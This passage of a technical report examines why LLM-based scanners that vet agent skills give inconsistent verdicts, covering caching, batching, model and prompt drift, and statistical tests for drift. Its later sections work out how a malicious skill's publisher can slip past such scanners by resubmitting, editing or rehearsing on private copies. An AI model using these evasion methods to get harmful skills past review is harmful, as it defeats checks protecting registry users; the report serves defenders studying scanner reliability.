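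Fu and colleagues expect models that give shorter answers to vary less, because each token is another chance to diverge. They also suggest that a single run could show how likely an answer is to vary, since the model's output scores show which tokens had middling probabilities. A scanner could use these scores to flag submissions whose analysis contained many near ties between possible next tokens. It would need a model service that returns the scores, and someone would have to test whether they predict changes in the verdict.

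### Text stored from earlier requests

A scanner that puts its own instructions first sends the same opening text with every submission. To save work, many servers use prefix caching, which stores the results of processing an opening and reuses them when the same text arrives again. This can change the scores even on a server that handles only one request at a time, because the reused results were calculated by adding numbers in a different order from the new ones.

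*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect with 80 tasks in which a model had to call software tools over several steps. The researchers set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and sent one request at a time. With prefix caching off, they repeated the workload on each of ten combinations of model, number format and serving program, and all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities were the same. With caching on, 36% to 91% of the tasks went differently from the runs without it, depending on the combination.

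Caching also makes a run's results depend on earlier requests. The serving program llama.cpp has an additional store, active by default, that keeps whole conversations. An identical second run differed on 31 of the 80 tasks with that store on, but on only one with it off. That task was first in the queue, so the cache was empty on the first run and held leftover text on the second. Something similar could happen when a publisher resubmits a skill minutes after it fails, because the first scan may have left its own text in the cache.

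When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each request, the answers repeated exactly. The variation came from what earlier traffic had left in the cache rather than from randomness in the server. Users can't see or specify the contents of that cache.

Compressing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) made the effect larger. People often compress weights from 16 bits each to eight or four, a step known as quantization, so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. For one Qwen model, caching changed 37.4% of the tasks with 16-bit weights, 59.5% with 8-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and ran them through the ordinary 16-bit kernels, the figure fell to about the level of the original model, so the compressed values caused little of the increase. The kernels that llama.cpp uses for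 compressed weights seem to be more sensitive to how the work is divided.

The same experiment shows how close the top two tokens' scores have to be for the top token to change. These are the counts for the 4-bit model.

| Lead of the top token | Positions | Changed with caching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
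| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Over 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

The score leads are on the same scale as those in the "safe" and "unsafe" example, so a verdict with a lead of 2 would almost never change for numerical reasons, while one with a lead of 0.02 might change half the time. Only about 0.6% of tokens had a lead below 0.1, but that is still about six tokens in a 1,000-token answer.

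Most of the resulting differences in wording were harmless. On 500 school mathematics problems, caching changed the 4-bit model's text in 45.4% of cases but changed whether the final answer was right in only 12 (2.4%). The model solved 453 problems without caching and 459 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The 2.4% rate could be too low for legitimate skills that look suspicious. Different lines of reasoning can still reach a mathematics problem's one right answer, but they may not reach the same verdict on such a skill. *Same Request, Different Answer* used small models on consumer graphics cards, and the rates may well differ for the models that registries use.

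### Why agents have more ways to diverge

In tests by Yang and colleagues with Qwen3.6, AI-Infra-Guard's agent processed about 306,200 tokens per skill, compared with about 11,300 for skill-scanner's single prompt. Much of the agent's total is repeated input, because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at each step. This repetition gives prefix caching more input to reuse, and the agent also writes more text in which tokens can change.

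*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the surrounding program interprets the model's text as an action and adds the result to the next prompt. A changed token affects how the model interprets the files in a single-prompt scanner, but in an agent it may be part of a file name, so that one scan opens the script that reads the access key while another opens the README and stops there. The two scans then base their verdicts on different evidence.

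Each task run for *Same Request, Different Answer* took about ten requests. The first changed token typically appeared in the first few, so the change could spread through most of the task.

Some causes of varying verdicts lie outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, timeouts and the rules for interpreting the model's output. Fixing the random seed doesn't control any of these. Yang and colleagues turned off web access and code execution when they tested skill-vetter, so changing web pages can't explain why its verdicts changed in their experiment.

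### Seeds and higher precision

A seed fixes the random draws but not the scores, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge if the batch size changes. The usual sampling function can also return different draws when the batch changes.

SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has replaced that function with a method described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang uses the seed to generate a noise value for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the scores are the same, the same seed will always give the same token, even at temperature 1. This would let a registry get repeatable scans from a model that works better with some randomness.

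Fixing the seed makes a verdict consistent, but a close decision is still arbitrary. If a skill has a 50.5% chance of being judged "safe", the scanner will always pass it with one seed and always block it with another, so the publisher's verdict depends on which seed someone chose.

Calculating with higher precision makes each rounding error smaller, so fewer near ties are close enough to reverse. Fu and colleagues summarise earlier work in which 32-bit numbers made outputs more stable than the usual 16-bit formats. Storing the weights in 32 bits doubles the memory they need, from about 16 to 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. Some rounding error remains, so some outputs could still change.

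### What batch-invariant kernels cost

Batch-invariant kernels eliminate the effect of batch size, provided that the whole calculation uses them. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman request with its own batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels are slower because their fixed order of addition prevents them from rearranging the work to suit the batch.

The lab measured this with a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters producing 1,000 short answers. Ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better kernel for attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones) took 42 seconds. LMSYS describes the improved version as a slowdown of 61.5%, which is the increase in running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Throughput, the work done per second, falls by about 38%.

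LMSYS then built the same idea into SGLang and reported that runs took 34.35% longer on average, which cuts throughput by about 26%. The slowdown ranged from 24% to 46% with the two faster attention programs and from 45% to 55% with a third. To test this deterministic mode, LMSYS repeated the same prompts 50 times in batches of varying composition. The normal mode produced up to 18 different answers to one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one answer for each prompt.

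These slowdowns may be larger in practice, for two reasons. LMSYS turned off prefix caching for its speed tests, so the comparison leaves out the time that a normal server saves by reusing text. The tests also used 256 requests at a time, and batch-invariant kernels lose the most speed when the batch is small. Gond and colleagues tested a batch of 11 requests, and SGLang produced 931 tokens a second when none of them needed a repeatable answer. When one did, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. Thinking Machines Lab put the speed loss for the matrix multiplication kernel, which handles the largest part of the work, at about 20%, whereas Gond and colleagues measured 63% on their own hardware.

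In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode also lacked support for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for models spread over more than two chips. The Qwen3.6 model that Yang and colleagues used in their tests is a mixture of experts. The lack of support for mixture-of-experts models seems to have been due to unfinished engineering, since the Feynman test also used such a model and batch-invariant kernels made its answers identical.

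### Checking tokens after the fact

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoids slowing down the whole batch. It relies on their observation that most tokens come out the same whatever the batch. The server generates tokens in the ordinary fast way but holds them back from the user while it recalculates a short run of them, in groups of a fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. Tokens that match go to the user. If one doesn't, the server discards everything from that token onwards and continues from the last match.

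Checking is faster than writing because the server can process all the tokens in a run together instead of one after another. In tests by Gond and colleagues, more than half of the requests needed no correction. The server runs the check only on requests for a repeatable answer, and the researchers report speeds close to the normal maximum when few such requests come in.

This arrangement suits a company whose server handles chat, coding and a few security scans. A registry with its own scanning server would gain less from being able to choose which requests to check, because it would want to check them all.

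A simpler option for a small registry is to run one request at a time with prefix caching off. *Same Request, Different Answer* found no differences under those conditions. In tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-scanner took about 69 seconds per skill with Qwen3.6, so a single queue would get through about 1,250 skills a day. That may be enough for new submissions, but rescanning the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot would take almost eight weeks.

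Cost is a weak argument against repeatable scans with open-weight models. Yang and colleagues estimated that a scan by AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 costs less than half a cent at market prices. Scanning every skill in the ClawHub snapshot would cost about $314, and a 61.5% increase would bring that to about $508. Market prices are based on busy, efficient servers, so a registry running its own machines would probably pay more. Still, the computing cost looks small compared with the cost of switching to a model the registry can run itself.

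### What a registry can control

A registry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can hold nearly everything that affects the calculation constant, but one that sends its prompts to a remote service can control only what the provider allows.

| Cause of variation | Registry runs the model | Registry calls a remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Sets temperature zero or a seed | Sets them if the service accepts them |
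| Batch size | Uses batch-invariant kernels or scans one skill at a time | Provider decides |
| Stored text | Turns prefix caching off or clears it | Usually provider decides |
| Chips, precision and compression | Keeps them fixed | Provider decides |
| Files and web data that an agent consults | Saves copies and reuses them | Saves copies if the agent runs at the registry |

Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove the variation that comes from a provider's own servers. The registry can keep its prompt, rules and parser the same and record the settings it sent, but it can't hold the provider's batch size constant.

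Some registries now lack even this much control. Even if ClawHub ran SkillSpector in a perfectly repeatable way, the verdict could still change at the final GPT-5.5 call. The registry skills.sh uses outside scanning services, so it doesn't even control the prompt.

A registry can return consistent verdicts for identical files without making the model's arithmetic deterministic, by storing the first verdict and reusing it whenever the same files are submitted. This stops a submitter from getting a new verdict by resending an unchanged skill. But it makes the first verdict permanent even if it was partly due to chance, and it doesn't help an auditor who wants to check the verdict by rerunning the scan. Neither stored verdicts nor deterministic kernels prevent a small edit to a skill from changing its verdict, because changing even one word creates a new prompt.

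### A repeatable verdict can be wrong every time

Suppose a malicious skill passes 60% of scans at temperature 1 because "safe" is slightly more probable than "unsafe". At temperature zero, the model always picks the more probable token, so the skill passes every time. If "unsafe" were more probable, the scanner would block the skill every time. Whether temperature zero improves accuracy overall depends on how often the more probable answer is right, and making the scan repeatable doesn't change which answer is more probable.

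In a small test reported in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), lowering the temperature made a model's individual scores steadier but did not make its average scores more accurate. The model scored 30 texts, whose correct ranking the researchers knew, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for the same text was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, while the correlation between its average scores and the correct ranking stayed at about 0.88.

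That judge was fairly good to begin with, but some are not. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of another model's responses. Their scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.275 and 0.340. Changing the seed or kernel would not bring the scores of judges like these much closer to human ratings.

ClawHub's own rule engine, one of its scanners, already gives repeatable results. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt it from its source code and rescanned six published skills, they got the same decisions and supporting findings that ClawHub had published. They then ran it on their full test set, where it blocked none of the 591 benign skills but passed 820 of the 886 malicious ones.

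## What happens to verdicts when the model, prompt or scanner changes?

The variation described so far occurs while a scanner's settings stay the same, but the settings also change over time. An operator may choose a new reviewing model or rewrite the prompt, and programmers release new scanner code and rules. A company that hosts a model may also alter it without renaming it. Any of these changes can cause drift, a lasting change in verdicts on submissions that nobody has edited. Drift is hard to spot because repeated scans disagree even when nobody has deliberately changed anything. The amount of this disagreement is called the noise floor.

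### Switching to a different model

Yang and colleagues ran their accuracy tests with three reviewing models. The table gives each scanner's recall, then its false-positive rate.

| Scanner | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 95.1%, 17.8% | 94.1%, 17.6% | 88.1%, 16.6% |
| SkillSpector | 68.7%, 7.0% | 85.8%, 10.3% | 94.2%, 22.2% |
| skill-vetter | 93.0%, 6.3% | 92.4%, 7.1% | 94.6%, 30.8% |
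| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.5%, 13.6% | 79.8%, 7.3% | 86.1%, 8.5% |

Honest publishers would notice the switch from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 most with skill-vetter, which blocked 37 of the 591 benign skills with Qwen3.6 and 182 with GPT-5.4. Two benign skills got no verdict from Qwen3.6 because of errors, so at least 143 (24%) must have gone from pass to block. By comparison, two identical scans with Qwen3.6 disagree on only about 6% of all skills. The switch raised recall by less than two percentage points.

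Some blocks depend on what the model treats as acceptable content. When run with GPT-5.4, SkillSpector flagged a trading skill called vibetrader because it lacked risk warnings and didn't ask for confirmation before live trades. Those may be fair criticisms, but they aren't evidence that the skill is malicious.

The same model change can have opposite effects in two scanners. On the 95 malicious skills in MalWild, switching from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised the number that SkillSpector blocked from 46 to 94 but cut the number that skill-scanner blocked from 87 to 37. The scanners' decision rules probably explain this. SkillSpector's fixed rules would block 91 of these skills on their own, so its verdicts depend mainly on whether the model discards the rules' findings, and Qwen3.6 did so more often than the other models. In skill-scanner, the rules alone block only three, so nearly every block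 depends on what the model reports. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that works well in one scanner will work well in another.

AI-Infra-Guard's results on MalWild varied the most. Its F1 was 0.793 with Qwen3.6, 0.592 with GPT-5.4 and 0.159 with DeepSeek-V4, which blocked only nine of the 95 malicious skills. The drop from Qwen3.6 to DeepSeek-V4 is too large to be noise, since repeated runs with Qwen3.6 averaged 0.729 with a standard deviation of 0.061. On OASB, one of the synthetic datasets, DeepSeek-V4 did slightly better than Qwen3.6 (0.984 against 0.967), so an operator who tested the switch only on OASB would have missed the drop on MalWild.

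Part of the gap may come from the reasoning settings, since Qwen3.6 ran without reasoning in AI-Infra-Guard and DeepSeek-V4 ran at high reasoning effort. The three models also come from different developers, so the results show how much verdicts depend on the choice of model, not how much they change when an operator upgrades to a newer version of the same model.

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in Garak, a program that tests language models for security weaknesses. The study kept the tested models' outputs fixed and changed only the evaluator that decided whether each attack had worked. The evaluators disagreed in 22 of 25 attack categories.

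### Upgrading to a newer version

*SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) gives a better idea of how an upgrade might change verdicts. It tested older and newer OpenAI models on 76 malicious skills whose harmful behaviour is clear only from reading the instructions and code together. GPT-4o-mini detected 18 of them and the newer GPT-5.4-mini detected 60, so upgrading from one to the other would change at least 42 verdicts. The full-size GPT-5.4 detected 66.

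These models are several releases apart, so a single upgrade would probably have a smaller effect. All 76 skills are malicious, so the counts don't measure false positives. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 had the highest recall of the three models but blocked more than four times as many benign skills as either of the others.

Further training can change a model's verdicts just as much. Kim and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on examples of a larger model's analysis, and the number of skills it detected rose from 13 to 67.

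ClawHub seems to have upgraded its own reviewing model during 2026, from gpt-5-mini in April to GPT-5.5. Properly measuring the upgrade's effect on verdicts would require running both models on the same skills.

### Changes behind the same model name

A hosted model can also behave differently while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in 2023 that versions of the same hosted model a few months apart can differ. Those versions had separate dates, so a careful user could see that something had changed. When a single dated version gives different answers on different days, the user has a harder time telling what happened.

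Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran into this problem while preparing a different study, on whether one model can judge from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be right. They first ran two tests of whether the judging model would give the same reading twice, with pass marks fixed in advance, and it failed both. They logged 52,988 request attempts in all, but the two results come from much smaller samples.

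In the first test, a Qwen model rated how likely each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was to be correct, and the researchers ranked the solutions by rating. They repeated this in the same session and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation over 31 groups of solutions was 0.40, far below the 0.90 they had required.

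This was noise. A typical rating changed by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two closest solutions in a group were typically rated less than a billionth apart, so a tiny change could swap their order. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so correctness gave no basis for ranking them.

For the second test, the model ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers sent 100 of these requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent exactly the same requests again. The full ranking matched 78 times, against a required 99. (The 0.40 is a correlation and the 0.78 is a share of exact matches, so the two figures don't mean that the model was steadier overnight than within a session.)

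A registry that sees 22 of 100 answers change may be seeing ordinary variation between runs rather than a change the provider made to the model. Zhu and Zhang at first called this result overnight drift, but then repeated the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Over five more days in August 2026, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%.

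Nearly all the disagreement was therefore noise already present within a single day. Only about half a percentage point could be drift, or about three points at the upper end of the uncertainty range for the five-day round. Agreement within a day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing the researchers recorded beforehand distinguished the day with the lowest agreement. The experiment covered only a few days and one dated version, so it can't rule out a larger change in another month.

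Zhu and Zhang found the same pattern at four providers. Same-day agreement between rankings ranged from 74.0% for Mistral to 87.9% for DeepSeek, and waiting a day made almost no difference at any of them. Pass-or-block verdicts should change less often than these rankings did, because a ranking of ten items counts as changed if any two neighbours swap places. In the next-day test, the top choice matched 95 times out of 100.

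Some providers attach a "system fingerprint" to each reply, a code meant to identify the setup that produced it. In these tests, the fingerprint was a poor guide to whether answers would match. Mistral and Qwen returned no fingerprint. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in a single day's tests, and answers with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often than answers with different ones (85.4% against 88.4%). DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed the same throughout, yet about 12% of its rankings differed between runs.

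An operator can pin a model by requesting a dated version. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang quote, this fixes the model's weights, but changes to the serving infrastructure can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Pinning should prevent the large changes that come with a new model, but it doesn't remove the noise.

Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels, which had produced identical answers in tests by Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS. Excluding malformed replies, the model's repeated rankings matched 98.7% of the time on a quiet server, but only about 89% of the time with eight other streams of requests running. Zhu and Zhang don't know why. The result comes from one model and one serving setup, so it doesn't overturn the earlier ones, but it is a good reason to test repeatability under a realistic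 load before relying on it.

### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can affect verdicts as much as changing the model. After studying the mistakes of existing scanners, Yang and colleagues added two blocks of instructions to skill-vetter. The first tells the agent not to dismiss an attack it has already identified just because, for example, the skill contains no executable code. The second describes exceptions for benign behaviour and requires evidence from the skill itself, not just a way someone might misuse it.

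The exceptions address a common cause of false positives, access to credentials or local data, which was behind 36% of those the researchers examined. One blocked skill, clawcall, makes phone calls for its user and had sent its API key back to the service that issued it. The invented skill invoice-sync, which signs in to an accounting service, could be blocked for the same reason.

The researchers tried both prompts on 150 benign and 150 malicious skills from MalSkillBench that they hadn't used before. The table gives averages over three runs.

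| Model | Benign skills blocked, old prompt | New prompt | Malicious skills passed, old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.3 |

With GPT-5.4, the new prompt would let about 58 more of the 150 benign skills pass without any edits by their publishers. It also removed most of the difference between the models, so GPT-5.4's much greater strictness seems to have come largely from the original prompt. An old prompt could make a good new model look bad, so an operator who changes models may need to revise the prompt as well.

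Mean F1 improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset that Yang and colleagues tried. The exception was Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, where average misses rose from 109.3 to 114.3 out of 154. That rise could be chance, since the standard deviations were 5.0 and 3.2 over only three runs. Some of the smaller gains could also be chance, such as the drop from 12.7 to 7.7 in the table, where the standard deviations were 3.1 and 4.2.

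Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, looked instead for lines in skills that loosen human oversight, such as an instruction to publish a software release without asking for confirmation. Most of these lines are there for convenience and aren't malicious. The researchers labelled 400 short pieces of text, 61 of which loosened oversight, and used GPT-5.4 as the reviewing model in both skill-scanner and SkillSpector.

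Together the two scanners caught 31 of the 61, but only 28% of their flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.36. When Sanko and Tian gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked about oversight directly, it caught 37, and 71% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.65. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Nearly a quarter of the scanners' flags were on lines that protect oversight. One SkillSpector rule flags the phrase "do not auto-approve" as well as instructions to auto-approve.

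The comparison is a little unfair to the scanners because they look for attacks across a whole skill and got credit only if they raised a finding about the right line, while the direct prompt was about the labelled text itself. The scores are also for flagging pieces of text, not whole skills, so they don't show how many skills' verdicts would change. Still, they suggest that the model could recognise these lines much better than the scanners' results implied.

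Even the answer format can affect a model's ratings. In an early version of their experiment, Zhu and Zhang had the model answer with the letter A or B. When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. The ratings moved by a median of only 0.023, but they were close enough together for this to change the ranking. A similar edit to a scanner's prompt could plausibly change the verdict on a borderline skill, even if the programmer considered the edit cosmetic.

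### New scanner code and rules

New fixed rules are the easiest change to check, because a programmer can run the old and new rules over the same files and list every difference with almost no noise. A new HIGH rule in skill-scanner would block every skill it matches, while in SkillSpector the model could still discard the new rule's findings.

Changes elsewhere in the code can affect verdicts less predictably. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.3* (2026) changed how the scanner handles malformed replies from the reviewing model. It now records the affected part of the analysis as skipped instead of failed, keeps the rest and marks the report as incomplete. The final score could probably be too low or too high. If the malformed reply comes from one of the three analysers, its findings will be missing and the score may be too low. If it comes from the second pass, which reviews the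 findings, some that the model would have discarded may remain and the score may be too high.

The choice of model affects how often this happens. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, DeepSeek answered one of the 100 requests in the wrong format all ten times. A registry that switched to a model with such a repeatable error might get an incomplete scan of the same skill every time.

Verdicts can also change without a new release, because SkillSpector checks dependencies against a live database of vulnerable ones. NVIDIA provides an offline fallback for when the connection fails, so a finding could depend on whether the network was working. Yang and colleagues found that the dependency rule often drops or simplifies version numbers in its queries. A new database entry about an old version of a library could therefore count against a skill that uses a safe version.

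Published error rates can go out of date quickly for the same reasons. Yang and colleagues tested SkillSpector 2.1.5, although Sanko and Tian had used version 2.12.0 in a paper that came out about a month earlier. The recall and false-positive rates in the first table may not hold for the newer version.

### Telling drift from noise

An operator can measure drift by scanning a fixed set of skills twice with the old version of the scanner and once with the new one. Differences between the two old scans show how much verdicts vary when nothing has changed. If the operator changes only the model, the prompt or the code at one time, the test can also show which of them caused the drift.

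The numbers in this example are invented. A registry has a fixed set of 500 skills and is considering two new models, X and Y.

| Comparison | Pass to block | Block to pass | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, first scan and second scan | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Old model, second scan, and model X | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Old model, second scan, and model Y | 40 | 40 | 80 |

McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction. It ignores every skill that kept its verdict. If the new model is neither stricter nor more lenient overall, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b changes from pass to block and c changes from block to pass, the test statistic is

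(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. The two old scans give (13 − 11)² / 24, or 0.17, which chance could easily produce. For model X the value is (30 − 10)² / 40, or 10, and the exact probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.2%, so model X is almost certainly stricter than the old one.

Model Y's net change is zero because its changes cancel out. But it changed 80 verdicts, compared with a noise floor of 24, so it judges many skills differently. Comparing all three scans confirms this. Suppose that 92 skills got mixed verdicts across the two old scans and the scan with model Y, and that model Y was the one that disagreed on 68 of them. If nothing had changed, each scan would be the odd one out about equally often, on roughly 31 skills.

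The real results for SkillSpector show why the direction of changes is worth checking. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 changed at least 314 of the 1,477 verdicts, or 21%, which is close to the roughly 18% that differ between two identical scans with Qwen3.6. But the switch increased the number of blocked skills by 317, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

Drift is harder to detect in a noisier scanner. If 24 verdicts in a set of 500 skills change at random, a net shift of about ten skills is enough to stand out. Identical AI-Infra-Guard scans disagree about 17% of the time, so about 85 verdicts would change at random, and the net shift would have to reach about 18 skills.

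McNemar's test assumes that verdict changes on different skills are independent, which may not be true. With skill-vetter's new prompt and DeepSeek-V4, the number of misses on SkillSafetyBench varied so much that two runs of the unchanged scanner would typically differ by about 31 out of 154. A difference that large is always enough for the test to report drift.

More scans on different days would guard against this. With four scans of each version, the operator can compare the number of skills that each scan blocked. If the change had no effect, all four new scans would rank above or below all four old ones only about 3% of the time (2 of the 70 ways to pick four scans out of eight). This holds even if verdicts within each scan tend to move together.

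If the operator knows which skills are malicious, it can apply McNemar's test to errors instead of verdicts to test whether the new version is better, not just different. Sanko and Tian did this when they combined two text classifiers. The combination corrected 43 errors that one of the classifiers made on its own and introduced 20 new ones. If the two were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur by chance 0.5% of the time.

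The fixed set should include skills from real registries, because a purely synthetic set can be misleading, as the results for AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 show. Cost is not much of an obstacle. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, three scans of 500 skills with GPT-5.4 would cost about $46 in skill-scanner and $830 in AI-Infra-Guard. With Qwen3.6, the AI-Infra-Guard scans would cost about $7.

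### When a provider retires a pinned model

An operator can pin a model only until the provider retires it, and then has to switch whether or not a good replacement is ready. The operator has to run the old model's half of the drift test before then, preferably with several scans, because afterwards nobody outside the provider can run the model to measure its noise floor.

The stored verdicts are still useful for comparing later models on the same fixed set, but they can't show how the retired model would have judged a skill published after the model's retirement. A publisher who disputes an old verdict also can't have the same scan run again.

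Undated model names can change with less warning. Zhu and Zhang describe them as pointers that a provider can retire, and report that one provider retired its rolling names in mid-2026. If a provider instead points the name at a newer model, requests will keep working and the operator may notice only that the verdicts change. Zhu and Zhang recommend recording the model name returned with each reply, which can reveal the switch.

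If the old model name stops working, the scanner gets an error instead of an analysis, and what it does next depends on its code. A scanner that continued with only its fixed rules would miss many more attacks. Yang and colleagues measured a recall of 36.1% for skill-scanner's rules alone, compared with 95.1% when Qwen3.6 also reviewed the skills. SkillSpector's rules alone had a recall of 52.0%. Holding submissions until a working model has scanned them is safer, although it also delays honest publishers.

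A registry that uses an open-weight model can avoid a forced switch by keeping its own copy of the weights. To repeat an old scan years later, it would also need the same serving software and type of chip.

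## How much does a submitter gain by trying again?

A publisher whose tool fails a scan can submit it again and hope for a different verdict. If the tool has pass probability p, it fails one scan with probability 1 − p and fails k independent scans in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A malicious tool with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 40% chance of passing at least once in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20. If the registry goes by the latest verdict, one pass is enough to let people install the tool.

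Researchers in other fields have long known about this effect. In a clinical trial, researchers who keep testing their data until they get a significant result will too often conclude that an ineffective treatment works, so trial rules restrict early looks at the data. People who hunt for software flaws benefit from repeated runs, as the results for Mjolnir showed, but extra runs of a registry's scanner benefit the submitter.

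### Why 64% is usually too high

The formula assumes every tool has the same 5% chance of passing. But the average would also be 5% if half the tools never passed and the other half passed 10% of the time.

| Attempts | Every tool passes 5% of the time | Half never pass, half pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
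| 50 | 92% | 50% |

With the mixture, about 44% of the tools pass within 20 attempts, and no more than half can ever pass, however many attempts are made. Each block makes it more likely that the tool belongs to the half that never passes. After 10 blocks in a row, the chance that it can pass has dropped from 50% to 26%, so the eleventh attempt has a 2.6% chance of success. For any given average pass rate, retrying helps less when some tools are more likely to pass than others.

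The results for Cisco's skill-scanner fit this pattern. With Qwen3.6 it missed 4.9% of malicious skills in a single run, close to the 5% in the example. If every malicious skill had that chance of passing, about 14% of them would have received mixed verdicts over three runs. But Yang and colleagues found mixed verdicts on only about 70 skills in total, which would be 8% of the malicious skills even if all 70 were malicious. If the single run was typical, sending each malicious skill three times would get at most about 10% of them through, compared with 14% under the simple formula.

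Retrying works much better against AI-Infra-Guard on MalWild, the dataset of suspicious skills from real registries. In the single run, 26 of the 95 malicious skills (27%) passed. Over three runs, at least 49 malicious skills got mixed verdicts, and a mixed verdict includes at least one pass. So a submitter who sent each skill three times and kept the best result would have got at least 52% of them through. (The gain against ClawHub's final verdict could be quite different.)

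Both calculations are for identical files, and attempts made close together may gain less because their errors can be related.

### The same files, an edited version, or a private rehearsal

A submitter can try again in three ways, and a registry needs a different answer to each.

The simplest way to try again is to resubmit the same files. According to OpenClaw's *CLI*, the manual for ClawHub's command-line program, the program compares a fingerprint of the local files with what ClawHub already holds and stops if the content is already published. But a publisher can still publish matching content by specifying a new version number, which presumably leads to a new scan. Owners can also request a rescan of a published version and have the result replace the stored one. They must choose this before the scan starts, so they can't run ten scans and then pick which result to store. They could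 still request rescans until one passes.

The submitter can also edit the tool before resubmitting it. After a malicious verdict, ClawHub tells publishers to fix the listing, raise the version number and upload it again (OpenClaw, *Moderation and Account Safety*). Dishonest publishers can also use this route, which honest ones need.

The third way is to test a submission first on a private copy of the scanner. Anyone can run the open scanners that Yang and colleagues tested, and OpenClaw also publishes the ClawScan configuration for ClawHub. ClawHub now scans only files that a user has uploaded as a version, which keeps those attempts on the registry's record, but it can't record scans that people run on their own computers.

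Rehearsing with private scans improves a submitter's odds because the submitter can choose which version to send. In a hypothetical example, a submitter has 20 edited versions of a tool, one that would pass 90% of scans and 19 that would pass 5%. A version picked at random has a 9% chance of passing the registry's scan. If the submitter first scans each version five times in private and sends one that passed at least four times, the chance rises to about 83%, and the registry receives only one submission. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, those 100 private scans would cost about 47 cents with AI-Infra-Guard and Qwen3.6, or about $55 with GPT-5.4.

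The example assumes that the private copy has the same pass probabilities as the registry's scanner. A real copy may lack some of the registry's evidence, such as information about the publisher's account. But an outsider can reproduce a fixed rule engine very closely, as Yang and colleagues did with ClawHub's own.

### What a deterministic scanner changes

If a scanner always gives the same verdict on the same files, a submitter gains nothing by resubmitting a blocked tool unchanged.

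A deterministic scanner doesn't stop a submitter from trying edited versions of a tool. Suppose a borderline tool passes about 10% of scans when the model chooses its words at random. With a deterministic scanner, each version of that tool always passes or always fails, but perhaps one version in ten will pass. A submitter who tries 20 edited versions could therefore gain about as much as they would have from 20 random scans of one version.

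Determinism also makes rehearsal more exact. If the private copy reproduces the registry's calculation, the submitter in the earlier example needs one scan per version instead of five, and a version that passes in private is certain to pass at the registry. A registry that uses a remote model provider is harder to copy this closely, for the same reason that its verdicts are hard to repeat.

### Are small edits really fresh draws?

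No one seems to have measured this directly for skill scanners. Yang and colleagues rescanned identical files but did not test edited ones. The case for treating a scan of a slightly edited file as a new random draw is indirect. One changed token early in an analysis can lead the model to a different finding, and an edit changes the input before the analysis begins. Small changes to a scanner's instructions can also move ratings that are close together, as Zhu and Zhang found when they swapped two answer letters.

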